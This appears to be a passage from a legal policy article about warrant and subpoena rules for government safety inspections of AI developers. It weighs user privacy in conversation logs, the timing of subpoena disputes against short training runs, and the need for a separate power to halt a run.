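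User conversations get the strictest procedure because users have the most to lose and take no part in the other procedures. A developer can contest a subpoena or negotiate the terms of a visit, but its users won't know about either, and the developer may be unable or unwilling to argue for them. Giving the developer precompliance review therefore does little to protect users, and a plan that selects a company for inspection gives no reason to suspect any particular user.

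A lower standard might survive, because a government lawyer could argue that officials who want to check safeguards, not investigate anyone, should need only an administrative warrant to read a random sample without names. But relying on that argument is risky after *Chatrie*, where obtaining data without names still counted as a search. The separate approval for identifying a user is based on the concern that Justices Jackson and Sotomayor raised in that case. The statute should also require the agency to notify users whose conversations it has read, after any delay that a judge finds necessary.

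This would leave safety officials unable to browse conversations for kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of. They could still do some of this with the conversations of users who agree to take part. Volunteers would probably not include people planning an attack, so the study would be better at finding faulty safeguards than at finding criminals.

### What the government gives up

Under the redrafted power, the government keeps more of the element of surprise than defenders of warrantless entry might expect. Inspectors can still arrive unannounced, and in a real emergency they can enter without a warrant. Otherwise, they cannot enter a developer's server hall on a hunch or a rumour. Either the inspection plan must already cover the site or a judge must find enough evidence.

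The agency would also have to show a judge its plan for selecting sites, so that the judge could check whether the plan selected a particular site. But the government's current testing framework is secret. The agency could submit some sensitive details under seal, but it would have to publish the basic rules for choosing sites. The drawback is that publication might help a developer stay just below the threshold.

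The largest drawback of letting developers contest a subpoena is delay. If a dispute lasts three months, a 29-day training run will have finished long before the agency sees the records, and the developer may have released the model. Preserving the records lets officials establish later what happened, but it does not stop the run or the release. Congress could shorten the dispute by giving the developer five working days to object and the court ten more to rule, with the records sealed in the meantime. To stop a dangerous run before then, officials would need a separate power to halt it, because a right to inspect, with or without a warrant, does not include that power.
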